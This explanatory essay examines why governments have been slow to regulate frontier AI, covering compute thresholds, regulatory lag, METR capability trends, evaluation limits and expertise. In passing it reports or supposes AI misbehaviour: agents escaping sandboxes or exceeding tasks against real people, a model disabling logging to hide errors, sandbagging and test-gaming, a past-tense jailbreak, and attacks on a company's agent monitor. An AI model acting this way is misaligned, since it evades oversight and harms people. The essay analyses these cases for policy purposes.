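# Why governments have found it hard to regulate the risks of frontier AI models

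## Frontier models and the governments that have rules for them

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. "General-purpose" means that the same model can write software, answer medical questions and draft a contract. An agent is such a model connected to tools and allowed to work through a long task with little supervision. A few companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, build nearly all frontier models, which people use all over the world.

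Governments have publicly expressed concern about the worst harms frontier models might cause since at least 2023, but few have passed laws to address them. By December 2026, the European Union and California had laws in force that dealt directly with frontier models, and New York had passed one that would take effect in January 2027. The US federal government and the United Kingdom relied mostly on companies' cooperation. China had rules for AI services that companies offer to the public, but no general AI law. People disagree about why progress has been so slow, and their disagreement is hard to follow without a few definitions.

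The models that count as "frontier" change over time, so a legislature needs a definition based on something it can measure. California's Senate Bill 53, whose full text is in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a frontier model as one trained using more than 10^26 arithmetic operations (a one followed by 26 zeros), including any later fine-tuning. A figure of this kind is called a compute threshold. The federal government chose a test of ability instead. In the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, an executive order of 2 June 2026, President Trump told the director of the National Security Agency to decide which models count, using a classified test of their hacking ability. An enormous model that was bad at hacking would therefore be a frontier model under California's law but not under the federal order, while a smaller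 model that was good at hacking could be one only under the order.

A guardrail rule is a legal duty or government power meant to prevent or limit serious harm from a frontier model. Much of what people call AI regulation doesn't fit this definition. The European Commission's *AI Act*, its official guide to the EU's law, describes four levels of risk that concern uses of AI. The law bans social scoring and treats software that sorts job applications as high-risk, however capable the underlying model is. The relevant part of the law is a separate chapter on general-purpose models. China's amended Cybersecurity Law also falls short of this definition. Its new Article 20, as the Library of Congress' *China* (2026) summarises it, commits the state to support AI research, training data and computing power. The article also calls for better risk prevention and supervision, but Legal 500's *Topics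 and Regulatory Trends in China's AI Governance* notes that it sets no detailed duties for companies.

Regulatory lag is the time between a risk becoming visible and a binding rule on it taking effect. Both the start and the end need to be defined precisely, and the dates of actual rules make this easier.

### The dangers that the rules name

California's law has the most explicit list. It defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable risk that a frontier model will materially contribute, in a single incident, to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in property damage. Only certain kinds of incident qualify.

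Misuse is the most familiar of these dangers. Someone with a grudge and a little biology training could ask a model why his cultures keep dying and get an expert's answer. A criminal could set an agent to break into a hospital's network unsupervised. The California definition covers expert-level help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and cyberattacks that a model carries out without meaningful human oversight. In Britain, the head of the security service MI5 has described rogue actors' interest in using AI for attack methods and biological weapons, according to the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026).

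Loss of control is a situation in which an AI system acts against its operators' wishes and they cannot reliably stop it. It can happen without anyone acting maliciously. For example, a company's agent working in a sealed test environment might find a way out to the open internet and keep working there after staff have told it to stop. The British government now uses the term too. The Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) describes the risk as one "where autonomous AI systems evade human oversight".

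Internal use means a company's use of a model in its own work, whether or not it later releases the model. For example, an unreleased model might maintain the company's servers and switch off the logging that would have exposed its mistakes. A rule that applies only once a model is released would not cover this. California's law expressly covers internal use, but China's rules on generative AI exempt companies that develop or use the technology without offering it to the public in China.

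To steal a model, a thief copies its weights, the numbers that are adjusted during training and determine what the model does. Because the weights are stored in computer files, an employee could copy them and hand over the whole model. The recipient could then run it on other machines and train it to stop refusing to help with weapons.

The last danger is AI speeding up its own development. The extreme case is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design and train their own more capable successors with little human input. A company might set its best model to improve its training methods on a Friday and find on Monday that the model its safety staff have spent weeks testing is already out of date. Lawmakers have put very little of this into legal text. Recital 110 of the EU act, part of the explanatory preamble, mentions models "training other models" among possible risks. California's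 definition of catastrophic risk does not include it, and the state's law addresses the subject only indirectly, through the provisions on internal use.

### Who can act, and with what kind of power

A legislature can create a new duty and attach a penalty to it. The US Congress has not done so for frontier models, though *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a draft under negotiation in September. The draft would put a duty of care on AI companies, give the federal government power to block unsafe models, and override state AI laws (preemption). China's legislature included AI legislation in its work plans for 2025 and 2026 but has not published an official draft. On 3 November 2026, an official of the state planning agency promised to speed up a comprehensive law, as Caixin's *中国将加快推进人工智能基础性综合性立法* (2026) reported the next day.

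Executives (presidents, governors, ministers) can act within days, but mostly with powers that a legislature has already given them. For example, in the June order Trump told the Attorney General to prioritise using existing fraud and hacking laws against people who use AI to break into computers, and directed agencies to work on cyber defence. He also specified that the order's section on frontier models does not authorise any compulsory licence or approval before release. An order like this binds federal agencies but not AI companies.

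A president can also use executive power against AI rules. Trump's earlier order of 11 December 2025 directs federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that get in the way of a "minimally burdensome national standard", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). The order does not itself cancel any state law, because that takes Congress or a court.

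In the EU, the AI Office, a body within the European Commission, applies the law from day to day. Stan (2026) reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to inspect general-purpose models, restrict their sale and fine their makers. New York is setting up an office in its Department of Financial Services with authority to write further rules. Britain's AI Security Institute tests models, with great skill by the committee's account, but it is not a regulator and depends on companies to give it access.

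Courts decide whether a company has broken a rule and whether the rule was lawful, but only once somebody brings a case. International bodies have the least direct power, because they act through the consent of member states and cannot fine an AI company or stop a release. The newest, the World AI Cooperation Organization, opened in Shanghai in July 2026 to advance both AI development and coordinated governance. *Notes from the Asia-Pacific region* (Li, 2026) calls it the first intergovernmental organisation dedicated to AI.

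### Rules, standards and promises

A rule is binding if the state can punish a company for breaking it. In California the Attorney General can seek up to $1 million for each violation. New York's law originally allowed $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, until the legislature cut the figures to $1 million and $3 million, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. (Both laws reserve many of their duties for developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue, so these are not frightening sums.)

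A standard is a document in which specialists set down an agreed way of doing something, such as managing data or testing a product. It has no legal force until a law or contract refers to it, which is easy to miss in official announcements. Xinhua's *China leads development of 78 international standards on AI* (2026) reports 29 foundational standards, on subjects such as data governance and trustworthiness, and 49 for particular sectors, including smart cities and manufacturing. A company would not break the law merely by ignoring them.

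A voluntary commitment is a company's public promise on safety that no law enforces. Large developers had already made such promises in published safety frameworks, which described how they would test for dangerous abilities and what they would do if they found any. A company was free to weaken its framework later. California's legislature found the resulting disclosures too uneven to protect the public, so the state now requires large developers to publish a framework and comply with it, though each company still writes most of its framework's content. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* describes the law as an attempt to turn years of corporate promises into accountability that the state can enforce.

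The federal arrangement in the United States remains voluntary, but developers make their commitments to the government. Under the June order, they may give agencies access to a covered model for up to 30 days before they plan to release it to other trusted partners. This pre-release access lets a government body test the model before the public can use it. The order creates no penalty for a company that declines.

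### The position in December 2026

| Government | Main instrument | Date | Does it bind companies? |
|---|---|---|---|
| European Union | AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689 | In force 1 August 2024; duties for general-purpose models from 2 August 2025; enforcement from 2 August 2026 | Yes |
| US federal government | Executive order on AI innovation and security | 2 June 2026 | No |
| California | Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) | Signed 29 September 2025; in force 1 January 2026 | Yes |
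| New York | Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act | Signed 19 December 2025; final version 27 March 2026; in force 1 January 2027 | Not yet |
| China | Interim Measures for generative AI services | In force 15 August 2023 | Yes, for services to the public in China |
| United Kingdom | No frontier AI law; testing by the AI Security Institute | Institute founded 2023 | No |

New York has two signing dates because Governor Kathy Hochul approved the bill in December 2025 on condition that lawmakers would amend it. Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) describes how closely the result follows California's act. China's entry comes from the official text of the Interim Measures, the Cyberspace Administration of China's *生成式人工智能服务管理暂行办法* (2023). The measures are binding and early, but they cover public-facing AI services in general and have no separate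 category for frontier models. The British entry may change. In October 2026 the government said it would consider using its Cyber Security and Resilience Bill to deal with AI incidents, including loss of control, and AI minister Kanishka Narayan promised to "legislate wherever necessary".

The table supplies the end of the lag. The sensible date to take is the day on which companies have to obey, since a signature can come a year earlier, as it did in New York. (One could argue for a later date still. In the EU, companies had duties for a year before the Commission could enforce them.)

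The starting date is harder to choose. Researchers warned about loss of control decades ago, when no machine could have posed the problem, so counting from those warnings would make every government look hopelessly slow. Counting from the first serious injury would make governments look faster than they were. A fair compromise is to count from the first dated public document in which governments accept that the danger is real. For misuse and loss of control, that document is the Bletchley Declaration of 1 November 2023, in which the EU and 28 countries, including the United States, China and Britain, acknowledged that frontier AI could cause serious and even catastrophic harm.

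The lag between the declaration and rules taking effect was 21 months in the EU and 26 in California, and it will be 38 in New York. In Britain and at the federal level in the United States, no such rules had taken effect by December 2026, 37 months after the declaration. The Chinese measures took effect before the declaration, so this measure of lag does not apply to them.

These figures depend on the starting date. SB 53 went from introduction to legal force in just under a year, but it followed an earlier California bill, SB 1047, that the governor vetoed in 2024. The lag also differs by risk. The declaration had nothing specific on theft of model weights or on AI speeding up its own development, so the lag for those risks must be measured from other dates. A short lag also doesn't show that a rule is good, since a government can pass a weak rule quickly.

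### Five accounts of the delay

There are five main explanations for why binding rules have come so slowly. The first, known as the pacing problem, is that law changes more slowly than technology and so falls further behind it. The second is that governments know too little about what the models can do, and about which safeguards work, to write sound rules. The third is that no government wants to be the first to restrain its own companies while competitors abroad keep building. The fourth, held by critics of the industry, is that AI companies and their political allies have blocked or weakened rules that governments could otherwise have passed. The fifth is that the delay is not a failure, because early rules would probably target the wrong dangers and do more harm than they prevented.

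## The view that law is too slow for the technology

David Collingridge, who worked on technology policy at Aston University in England, made the argument now called the Collingridge dilemma in his 1980 book *The Social Control of Technology*. *The Moral Check* (Amin, Zinaida and Ali, 2026) traces the pacing problem to this book and to a 2011 volume by the legal scholar Gary Marchant and colleagues, *The Growing Gap Between Emerging Technologies and Legal-Ethical Oversight*.

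Collingridge's argument has four premises:

1. While a technology is new, a government can change its course cheaply, because few people depend on it.
2. At that stage, nobody can predict its effects well enough to know what to change.
3. The effects become clear only once the technology is well developed and in wide use.
4. By then companies and customers have built their plans around it, so changing it is slow and expensive.

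A government can therefore act easily or with good information, but rarely both. Faster lawmaking would not change this, because even a parliament that could pass a law overnight would have to decide when to pass it.

The pacing problem adds the technology's speed to this argument. If a technology takes thirty years to go from the laboratory to daily use, a government can watch it for a decade and still act before the fourth premise applies. But if the technology takes three years and a law takes five, the premise will already apply by the time legislators vote.

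Frontier AI seems to fit this description well. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), written with guidance from more than 100 experts, describes an "evidence dilemma" in which models improve quickly, while evidence about their risks emerges slowly and is hard to assess. It also warns that a government that acts too early may entrench a rule that doesn't work. Collingridge's premises don't include this risk, which means early action has more drawbacks than the first premise suggests. On the technology's own entrenchment, the report estimates that at least 700 million people use leading AI systems each week.

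Still, two of the premises are weaker for frontier models than for technology in general. Governments did foresee some of the effects, since the Bletchley Declaration named misuse and loss of control before either had caused a catastrophe. And entrenchment makes some rules much harder to impose than others. Withdrawing a model that millions of people use at work would be disruptive, but most of them would never notice a rule requiring its developer to secure the weights properly.

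### How far the models moved while the EU legislated

The European Commission proposed the AI Act on 21 April 2021. The act entered into force on 1 August 2024, and its duties for makers of general-purpose models began a year later. The Commission gained the power to enforce those duties on 2 August 2026, more than five years after the proposal.

METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, has a measure that allows a rough comparison. METR pays skilled people to do a set of software, machine learning and cybersecurity tasks, and records how long their successful attempts take. It then runs a model on the same tasks and fits a curve that predicts the model's chance of success from the human time. The model's time horizon is the human time at which the predicted chance is 50%. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a model with a two-hour horizon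 has about an even chance of completing a task that would take a person two hours, and it usually finishes faster than the person would.

METR's January 2026 update, *Time Horizon 1.1*, gives a doubling time of 196 days for the whole period from 2019 to 2025. At that rate, the 1,929 days between the Commission's proposal and its power to impose fines allow for 9.8 doublings, or roughly a 900-fold increase. If a model could manage ten-second tasks at the start of those 1,929 days, its successor could manage tasks of two and a half hours by the end.

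METR found a faster recent pace, with a doubling time of 131 days for models since 2023 and 89 days for models since 2024. Using the long-run average of 196 days up to the end of 2023 and 89 days after that gives about 16 doublings over the 1,929 days. This is probably a little high, because the long-run average already includes some of the fast years. The total is therefore at least ten doublings and perhaps as many as 16.

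One can check this without fitting a trend by comparing two models. METR estimates a horizon of 3.5 minutes for the March 2023 version of GPT-4 and 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released in November 2025. The horizon therefore doubled six and a half times in 32 months, which is half the time the EU took.

In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, the pseudonymous blogger ErnestScribbler (2026) reran the analysis, allowing for errors in the human times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, which would turn 9.8 doublings into between nine and eleven. The horizons of individual models were much less certain, but the count of doublings doesn't depend on them.

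More seriously, the doublings aren't equal steps. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed results for 26 models on 228 tasks and found that two-minute and thirty-minute tasks are almost equally hard for AI. Going from three minutes to thirty is therefore much easier than going from thirty minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. Some of the EU's ten doublings were therefore relatively easy. METR also warns that readings above 16 hours are unreliable on its current tasks. Its paper *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., November 2026) reported that the abilities useful in AI research were also getting harder to measure.

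The models changed a great deal while the EU legislated. Whether the EU was slow depends on the starting date, and the AI Act has more than one. The 2021 proposal contained nothing on general-purpose models. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, during the negotiations, and lawmakers then drafted a new chapter for the models behind such products. They reached political agreement in December 2023.

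For frontier models, it makes more sense to measure the delay from ChatGPT's release, 44 months before enforcement. At the 131-day pace, that period still contains about ten doublings. Believers in the pacing problem can fairly point out that the Commission's draft was out of date before parliament had voted on it. But lawmakers rewrote a long and complicated bill in about a year, which one wouldn't expect if law were simply unable to change quickly.

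Most of the remaining time was the grace period between entry into force and enforcement, which took up 24 of the 44 months. The length of a grace period is a political choice. Companies need time to comply, and the AI Office needed time to organise a code of practice, but a parliament that thought the danger urgent could have chosen six months. The EU's decision in 2026 to delay other parts of the act was also a political choice.

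Other governments reacted to ChatGPT much faster. Italy's data protection authority used existing privacy powers to block it about four months after its release, and China's Interim Measures took effect after eight and a half months. Neither action set rules specifically for frontier models, so the comparison is imperfect, but both suggest that the legal process doesn't have a fixed speed.

### Compute thresholds and why they age

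The pacing problem also affects rules that a legislature has already passed. Compute thresholds are the best example.

A common rule of thumb is that training a language model takes six operations (multiplications or additions) per weight for each token (a word or piece of a word) in the training text. Leading models at the start of 2025 used around 15 trillion tokens. With 100 billion weights, that comes to 6 × 10^11 × 1.5 × 10^13 = 9 × 10^24 operations, just under the EU's threshold of 10^25. With twice as many weights, the total is 1.8 × 10^25, over that threshold but far below California's 10^26.

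*Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (Caputo, 2025) explains that under Article 51 of the EU's act, a model above 10^25 operations is presumed to pose "systemic risk" unless there is reason to think otherwise. Its maker must then evaluate the risks, reduce them and report serious incidents. A smaller model can also be placed in this category if evaluations show high-impact capabilities or if the Commission decides it belongs there. California's law has no such route, so it doesn't cover models below 10^26 operations.

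Lawmakers had good reasons to base thresholds on the amount of computation used in training. Before training starts, a developer knows roughly how much computation a model will need, but nobody can test the model's abilities until much later. By the time lawmakers set the thresholds, researchers had also found "scaling laws", which showed that models improved predictably with more data and computation. Large training runs are very expensive, so a high threshold exempts small companies and university laboratories.

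No one believed that a model becomes dangerous at exactly 10^26 operations. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025), a Carnegie Endowment paper, describes the same figure in SB 1047, California's vetoed bill, as a rough way of catching the generation of models after GPT-4. It points out that nothing in the research literature singles out that number.

The problem began in September 2024, when OpenAI released o1, a model trained to reason through a problem before answering. It beat other frontier models at mathematics and programming, and it did better when given more time to think. This thinking uses inference compute, the computation a model does after training, each time somebody asks it a question. OpenAI also released o1-mini, a far smaller version that could outperform many frontier models in the same subjects and almost certainly used fewer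 than 10^26 operations in training. A few months later, o3-mini matched the full-size o1 in mathematics and coding.

A threshold based on training compute doesn't account for the computation a model uses after training. The same model may be harmless when it has ten seconds to work on a problem but useful to a criminal when it has ten hours. A company can also run hundreds of small models together on one task, each trained with too little compute to reach the threshold.

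Post-training, the further training that shapes a model after it has learned from its main body of text, also makes it hard to decide what counts toward a model's total training computation. It used to take about 1% of that computation, but by mid-2025 industry observers put it at 10 to 20%. California deals with part of this problem by including fine-tuning in the total. Ball and Ramakrishnan raise the harder question of whether to include the computation used to produce artificial training data, or used in a training run that failed and had to start again. If two states answered differently, the same model could count as a frontier model in only one of them.

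Thresholds also become too broad over time. As computation gets cheaper, more developers can afford 10^25 operations, and the threshold starts to cover models well behind the frontier. Regulators with few technical staff would then spend their time on the wrong companies.

In January 2025, amid growing talk that larger training runs were bringing disappointing results, Caputo warned that laws based on training scale might become less effective just as new methods took over. He was partly right. A year later, Bengio and colleagues found that gains came increasingly from techniques applied after initial training, but that more computation in initial training also continued to help. A threshold based on training scale therefore still gives regulators some information about a model, though less each year.

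### Possible remedies

Letting regulators change the threshold solves only part of the problem. The Commission already has a duty to keep the EU's criteria up to date. Under SB 53, California's technology department is to recommend changes to the law's definitions every year, though only the legislature can make them. A regulator can raise the threshold as computation gets cheaper, but changing it doesn't help with small reasoning models such as o1-mini. The count of operations no longer separates these from unremarkable models, so a threshold low enough to catch them would also catch many unremarkable ones.

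The Commission's power to designate a model by decision looks more useful because it doesn't depend on the compute count. Caputo doubts that it will replace the threshold in practice, because the AI Office can't evaluate every general-purpose model to find the worrying ones. Finding them was easier when everyone knew which few companies mattered.

Ball and Ramakrishnan propose regulating AI companies instead of trying to define which models are dangerous. Their sample text covers any developer that spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research and development in the past calendar year, or plans to in the current one. Such a developer might have to report regularly on any major new abilities or dangerous tendencies it had found in its models, so nobody would need to decide whether recent changes amounted to a "new model". The law could also cover dangers that don't come from any particular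 model's properties, such as an employee sabotaging the company's safety systems or the theft of a training method.

A company could try to stay under the $1 billion trigger by spreading its spending over several subsidiaries. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that banking and labour law already have tests for companies under common control, and that so few firms work at the frontier that the trick would be obvious. They admit that they have no very good answer to the possibility that dangerous abilities will spread. If a cheap model from a small developer could help someone build a biological weapon, the trigger would not cover it. They argue that the largest developers would still need special rules. That seems correct, but it means that company-based regulation works for the frontier and leaves open what to do about developers a year or two behind it.

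They also discuss a hybrid, in which training one model above a threshold brings the whole company under the law. SB 53, which the governor signed less than three months after their paper appeared, is close to this. California's threshold is ageing, but this is less worrying than it first looks because a large developer needs only one big model to fall under the law. The main gap is that the law doesn't cover a company that builds only small, very capable models.

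Another idea is to give rules an expiry date, which forces the legislature to look at them again. But even a two-year rule would last through almost four doublings at METR's long-run pace and about eight at the 89-day pace. Expiry is also risky where a legislature is deadlocked, because the rule lapses if legislators can't agree on a replacement. The US Congress would be a risky place to try this, since it hasn't managed to pass a first law on frontier models.

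Rules that change automatically avoid the deadlock, but someone has to decide in advance how they should change. For a compute threshold this isn't clear, since cheaper computation is a reason to raise it and better post-training is a reason to lower it. A law could instead add duties when a test shows that a model has a dangerous ability. The test would have to be reliable, but Bengio and colleagues report that models now more often tell tests from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations. Ball and Ramakrishnan add that a developer has less reason to look for dangerous abilities if finding one brings it under the law.

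Company-based duties look like the best of these remedies, at least for the largest developers. But most governments have yet to pass a first law, and these remedies help a law to last without getting one passed any sooner.

### Slow compared with what?

People who claim that regulation lags behind technology usually don't measure the lag, and there is no standard way to measure it. For the AI Act, the lag is 64 or 44 months depending on when the count starts, and a year shorter in either case if the count stops when companies' duties began.

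It is even harder to establish that the gap is *growing*. Amin and colleagues contrast exponential progress in AI with oversight that remains "bound to linear processes", but there is no agreed unit for the progress of law, so it's unclear what is supposed to be linear. Older technologies don't suggest that legislatures are getting slower. The United States took 23 years from the Wright brothers' first flight to pass a federal aviation law, and 58 years from the telephone patent to create the Federal Communications Commission. The EU's 44 months is short in comparison. AI has spread much faster than aeroplanes did, so the gap may have grown anyway, but that would need to be shown.

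Finance and medicine fit the pacing problem less well, because governments regulate them even though their products keep changing. A bank can quickly invent a new kind of loan, but its regulator doesn't need a new statute each time, because many of the rules apply to the bank itself. They set how much capital it must hold, what it must report, and when inspectors may visit. Ball and Ramakrishnan take finance as their model for this reason. They argue that approving each product suits medicines because developing a drug is slow and the process barely changes from year to year.

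Drug regulators have a further advantage that has little to do with how fast drugs change. A company can't sell a new drug until the regulator approves it, so a slow regulator delays the sale. In most places, companies can release frontier models without waiting for a regulator. A government could require approval before release, and then being slower than the technology would no longer mean that models went on sale before the regulator had acted. This would have serious drawbacks, including delays to useful models, but regulators can reduce the delays. The US Food and Drug Administration, for example, lets makers of AI medical devices describe planned changes in advance, so that it can approve them together with the original product.

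These comparisons weaken the case that the pacing problem explains the whole delay. Legislatures can give a regulator lasting powers over a changing industry, and some governments acted within weeks during the incidents of 2026. The pacing problem does explain why detailed technical rules go out of date, and why a government that starts with no regulator and no powers falls so far behind.

The comparison with finance is also limited because no one has a measure of a frontier model's safety equivalent to a bank's capital ratio. The international Basel standards require a bank to hold core capital worth at least 4.5% of its risk-weighted assets, and an inspector can check the figure. Capital rules are not a complete safeguard, since banks built up dangers that their regulators missed before the 2008 crisis. But without a similar measure for AI, even a regulator with full legal powers would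 still have to work out what to require of developers.

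## The view that governments know too little

People who hold this view think legislatures could act fast enough if they knew what to require. But nobody can yet say with much confidence how dangerous frontier models are or which safeguards would make them safer.

Governments therefore face what Bengio and colleagues call the "evidence dilemma". A government that acts too early may impose a useless or harmful rule, but if it waits for strong evidence, that evidence may come from the disaster it wanted to prevent. The danger of waiting is thus the harm itself, rather than the entrenchment of the technology described in the Collingridge dilemma.

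An example with invented figures shows when waiting makes sense. Suppose a rule would cost companies $1 billion, and officials see a 10% chance that a model will otherwise cause $50 billion of damage. If the rule would prevent half of that damage, its expected benefit is 0.1 × 50 × 0.5 = $2.5 billion, so it is worth passing even though the damage will probably never happen. If it would prevent only a tenth of the damage, the expected benefit falls to $0.5 billion, less than the cost. Doubt about whether the rule would work can therefore justify waiting, even though doubt about whether the danger is real isn't enough by itself. Even then, waiting only helps if somebody is collecting the missing evidence in the meantime.

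Governments know more about some risks than others. Bengio and colleagues find robust evidence on AI-generated media and on software vulnerabilities, while the case for several future risks rests on modelling, laboratory studies and theory. Governments lack evidence partly because the science is immature and partly because companies withhold much of what they know. Governments also have few people who could interpret the evidence.

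### What a test can prove

An evaluation is a test of what a model can do or how it behaves. Any law that treats dangerous models differently from harmless ones will probably rely on evaluations. But legislators want to know how a model will behave once millions of people have it, which its behavior during a test may not show.

Part of the difficulty is sampling error. Suppose a model gives real help with a weapon in one of every 1,000 attempts to get it. A tester who makes 300 attempts has a 74% chance of seeing no such failure (0.999^300 ≈ 0.74). If people make a million attempts after release, the model will help about 1,000 times. To be 95% confident that the failure rate is below one in 1,000, the tester would need about 3,000 attempts without a failure.

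Tests often don't resemble real use, and when they don't, a bigger sample won't solve this problem. Bengio and colleagues describe harmful requests that got past a model's safety training once researchers put them in the past tense. In another study, researchers trained models to sound warm and empathetic. The models' error rates rose by 10 to 30 percentage points, and the errors included unsafe medical advice, but their scores on standard tests barely changed. Models can also find shortcuts in multiple-choice tests, which makes them look more capable than they are. In experiments, some models have performed below their ability, which is called sandbagging.

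Engineers in older safety-critical industries often have to show that a system meets a numerical standard of reliability. Computer scientists can't yet show this for a frontier model. Examining the model's internal workings doesn't solve the problem, because the available methods for explaining them depend on large simplifications.

More realistic tests carry their own risks. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) gave agents internet access during a hacking evaluation because a real attacker would have it. In a few runs, the agents went well beyond their task and acted against real people. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) recounts that the institute paused its highest-risk hacking evaluations while it tightened internet controls and set up live monitoring. The institute was ready to resume most of its evaluation work by the start of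 October. The models being tested also keep changing, and AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reported in December that frontier models are becoming harder to oversee.

Companies can also respond to a test strategically. *Incentive Aware AI Regulations* (Singh, Rodemann and colleagues, 2026) studies a regulator who can see a model's outputs but not its inner workings. In this setup, companies pay a fee to enter the market, and what they can then earn depends on their test results. The regulator wants every company to expect a profit if it meets the requirement and a loss if it doesn't.

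Singh and colleagues prove that such a scheme exists only if the set of failing results is closed and convex. Roughly, convexity means that mixing two failing models at random always gives another failure. Many sensible rules don't meet this condition. Suppose a rule requires a company's service to refuse at least 70% of weapons requests and at least 70% of hacking requests. One model refuses 95% of the weapons requests and 55% of the hacking requests, and a second model does the reverse. Both fail. But a company that sends each request to one of the two at random will refuse 75% of each kind and pass, without improving either model. A regulator could tighten the rule to exclude the mixture, but would then exclude some companies that meet the original requirement. Singh and colleagues ran their experiments on fairness and similar requirements, not on weapons or hacking, though the proof doesn't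 depend on the subject.

Evaluations can still help lawmakers. A single test in which a model breaks into a secure network is enough to show that it has that ability, though a test that finds no dangerous ability proves little. In 2025 several developers added safeguards to new models because their tests couldn't rule out that the models would help a novice build a biological weapon. A law could similarly require developers to take precautions until they can show that the precautions are unnecessary. This would be expensive for models that turn out to be harmless, but it would let governments act before the science is settled.

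### Evidence that companies hold

Even with better tests, governments would depend on developers for much of their information. The companies know what data they used, what went wrong during training and how their unreleased models perform. Outsiders can't easily reproduce the work, since building a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars.

The best-documented case is of AI speeding up its own development. Between 12 August and 29 October 2026, Anthropic gave METR, the organisation behind the time-horizon measurements, test scores for unreleased models, internal training data and interviews with researchers. METR didn't ask to try the unreleased models itself. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that most of METR's team concluded Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October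 2025. The team wouldn't have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 times or 3 times as fast.

Under the agreement, Anthropic could redact anything that wasn't already public, and METR could say where a redaction mattered. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that the company redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR couldn't describe some of the redactions clearly without revealing what they covered. Anthropic said it made the redactions because the information could help other AI developers move faster.

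Readers can therefore check only part of the reasoning. In METR's main analysis of Anthropic's combined test scores, progress after October 2025 was 1.9 times as fast as before. Other assumptions about how difficult the tasks were gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of these assumptions fitted the data about equally well. METR settled on "about twice" partly because of other evidence, some of which the public can't see. A legislator who read only the news would have missed most of these doubts. AP (2026) summarised the finding as Anthropic developing its AI systems around twice as quickly as a year earlier, without mentioning well-specified tasks.

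Anthropic had also told the public less than it told METR. Its August risk report said that AI was speeding up research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, Anthropic gave a central estimate of just under two and added that the speedup might plausibly have passed two. METR calculated a speedup of 1.97 from one indicator in the private report and thought that "roughly two" would have been more informative. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but says it is plausible that they had already crossed the company's own early warning threshold.

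Anthropic's reason for the redactions deserves some weight, because if the details really would help competitors to speed up, publishing them could increase the danger that METR was trying to measure. But a government could receive the same evidence in confidence without publishing it, as tax and banking authorities do with trade secrets. The EU now has the power to demand it. Most governments still rely on what companies choose to show them, though Anthropic showed METR more than METR had expected.

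### Staff and money

Governments also need people who can make sense of the evidence. According to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026), the unit of the EU's AI Office that evaluates the most capable models had 36 people when enforcement began. They deal with some of the world's richest companies, which the Commission can fine up to 3% of their global turnover.

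The US government's testing centre, which began as the US AI Safety Institute, has a budget usually given as about $10 million a year. That is at most about 5% of the cost of developing one leading model, and Bengio and colleagues report that this cost has grown about 3.5-fold each year. Britain has committed more, starting with £100 million in 2023 for the taskforce that became AISI, though that money was for more than one year. METR, a nonprofit, raised commitments of around $71 million in six months of 2026.

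Neuillé (2025), in *"The Chicken Or The Egg" Of AI Regulation*, offers a historical reason for the shortage. Governments helped fund and shape the internet, so they employed people who understood it. Private companies have developed modern AI almost entirely with private money. A ministry that wants this expertise now has to hire from the industry it may want to regulate.

Still, having few staff may be less of a problem than it seems. In October 2026, one employee of METR and one of Redwood Research, another safety organisation, finished three weeks of attacking the system that OpenAI uses to monitor its own agents. They found several new weaknesses. The exercise took six person-weeks, so a team of 36 could in principle run dozens a year, even if it spent most of its time on other duties. The two testers had skills that are hard to recruit, but they also had permission to test the system.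 A government team of any size would need legal access to do this kind of work, but with that access even a modest team could learn a lot.

With enough money and access, a government laboratory can also answer questions that matter directly for policy. AISI found that recent models that anyone can download were about as good at hacking as frontier models that companies had released on their own servers four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025, the gap had been six to ten months. A minister considering restricting access to a dangerous model would want to know how soon a downloadable one might match it.

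### Rules that produce evidence

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, California's earlier frontier AI bill, partly because, he said, regulation must be based on empirical evidence. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) counters that a government that demands strong evidence before it regulates may never get it, because rules often produce that evidence.

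Some people think the existing evidence is biased towards harms that are easy to measure and that have happened before. The space shuttle Challenger flew nine successful missions before it broke apart on its tenth, and those successes made engineers take the warnings less seriously. Companies also choose what to disclose. In 2023 Microsoft's Bing Chat sometimes threatened its users, and Microsoft fixed the product without publishing a report on what went wrong.

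Casper and colleagues base their main argument on a distinction between substantive regulation, which limits what developers may do with AI, and process regulation, which governs how they go about it. In the food industry, banning an ingredient is substantive regulation, while requiring nutritional labels is process regulation. They accept that weak evidence can be a good reason to postpone a ban, but they think it is a reason to hurry with process rules. If a government requires developers to register their largest models, for example, it learns which models exist, and the main drawback is some unnecessary paperwork.

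They list 15 measures of this kind, including registration, independent risk assessments, incident reports and protection for whistleblowers. By their count, the EU had fully adopted nine and China three as of February 2025. Britain and the United States had each adopted one, a government AI institute. California has since required developers to report serious incidents and publish their safety frameworks.

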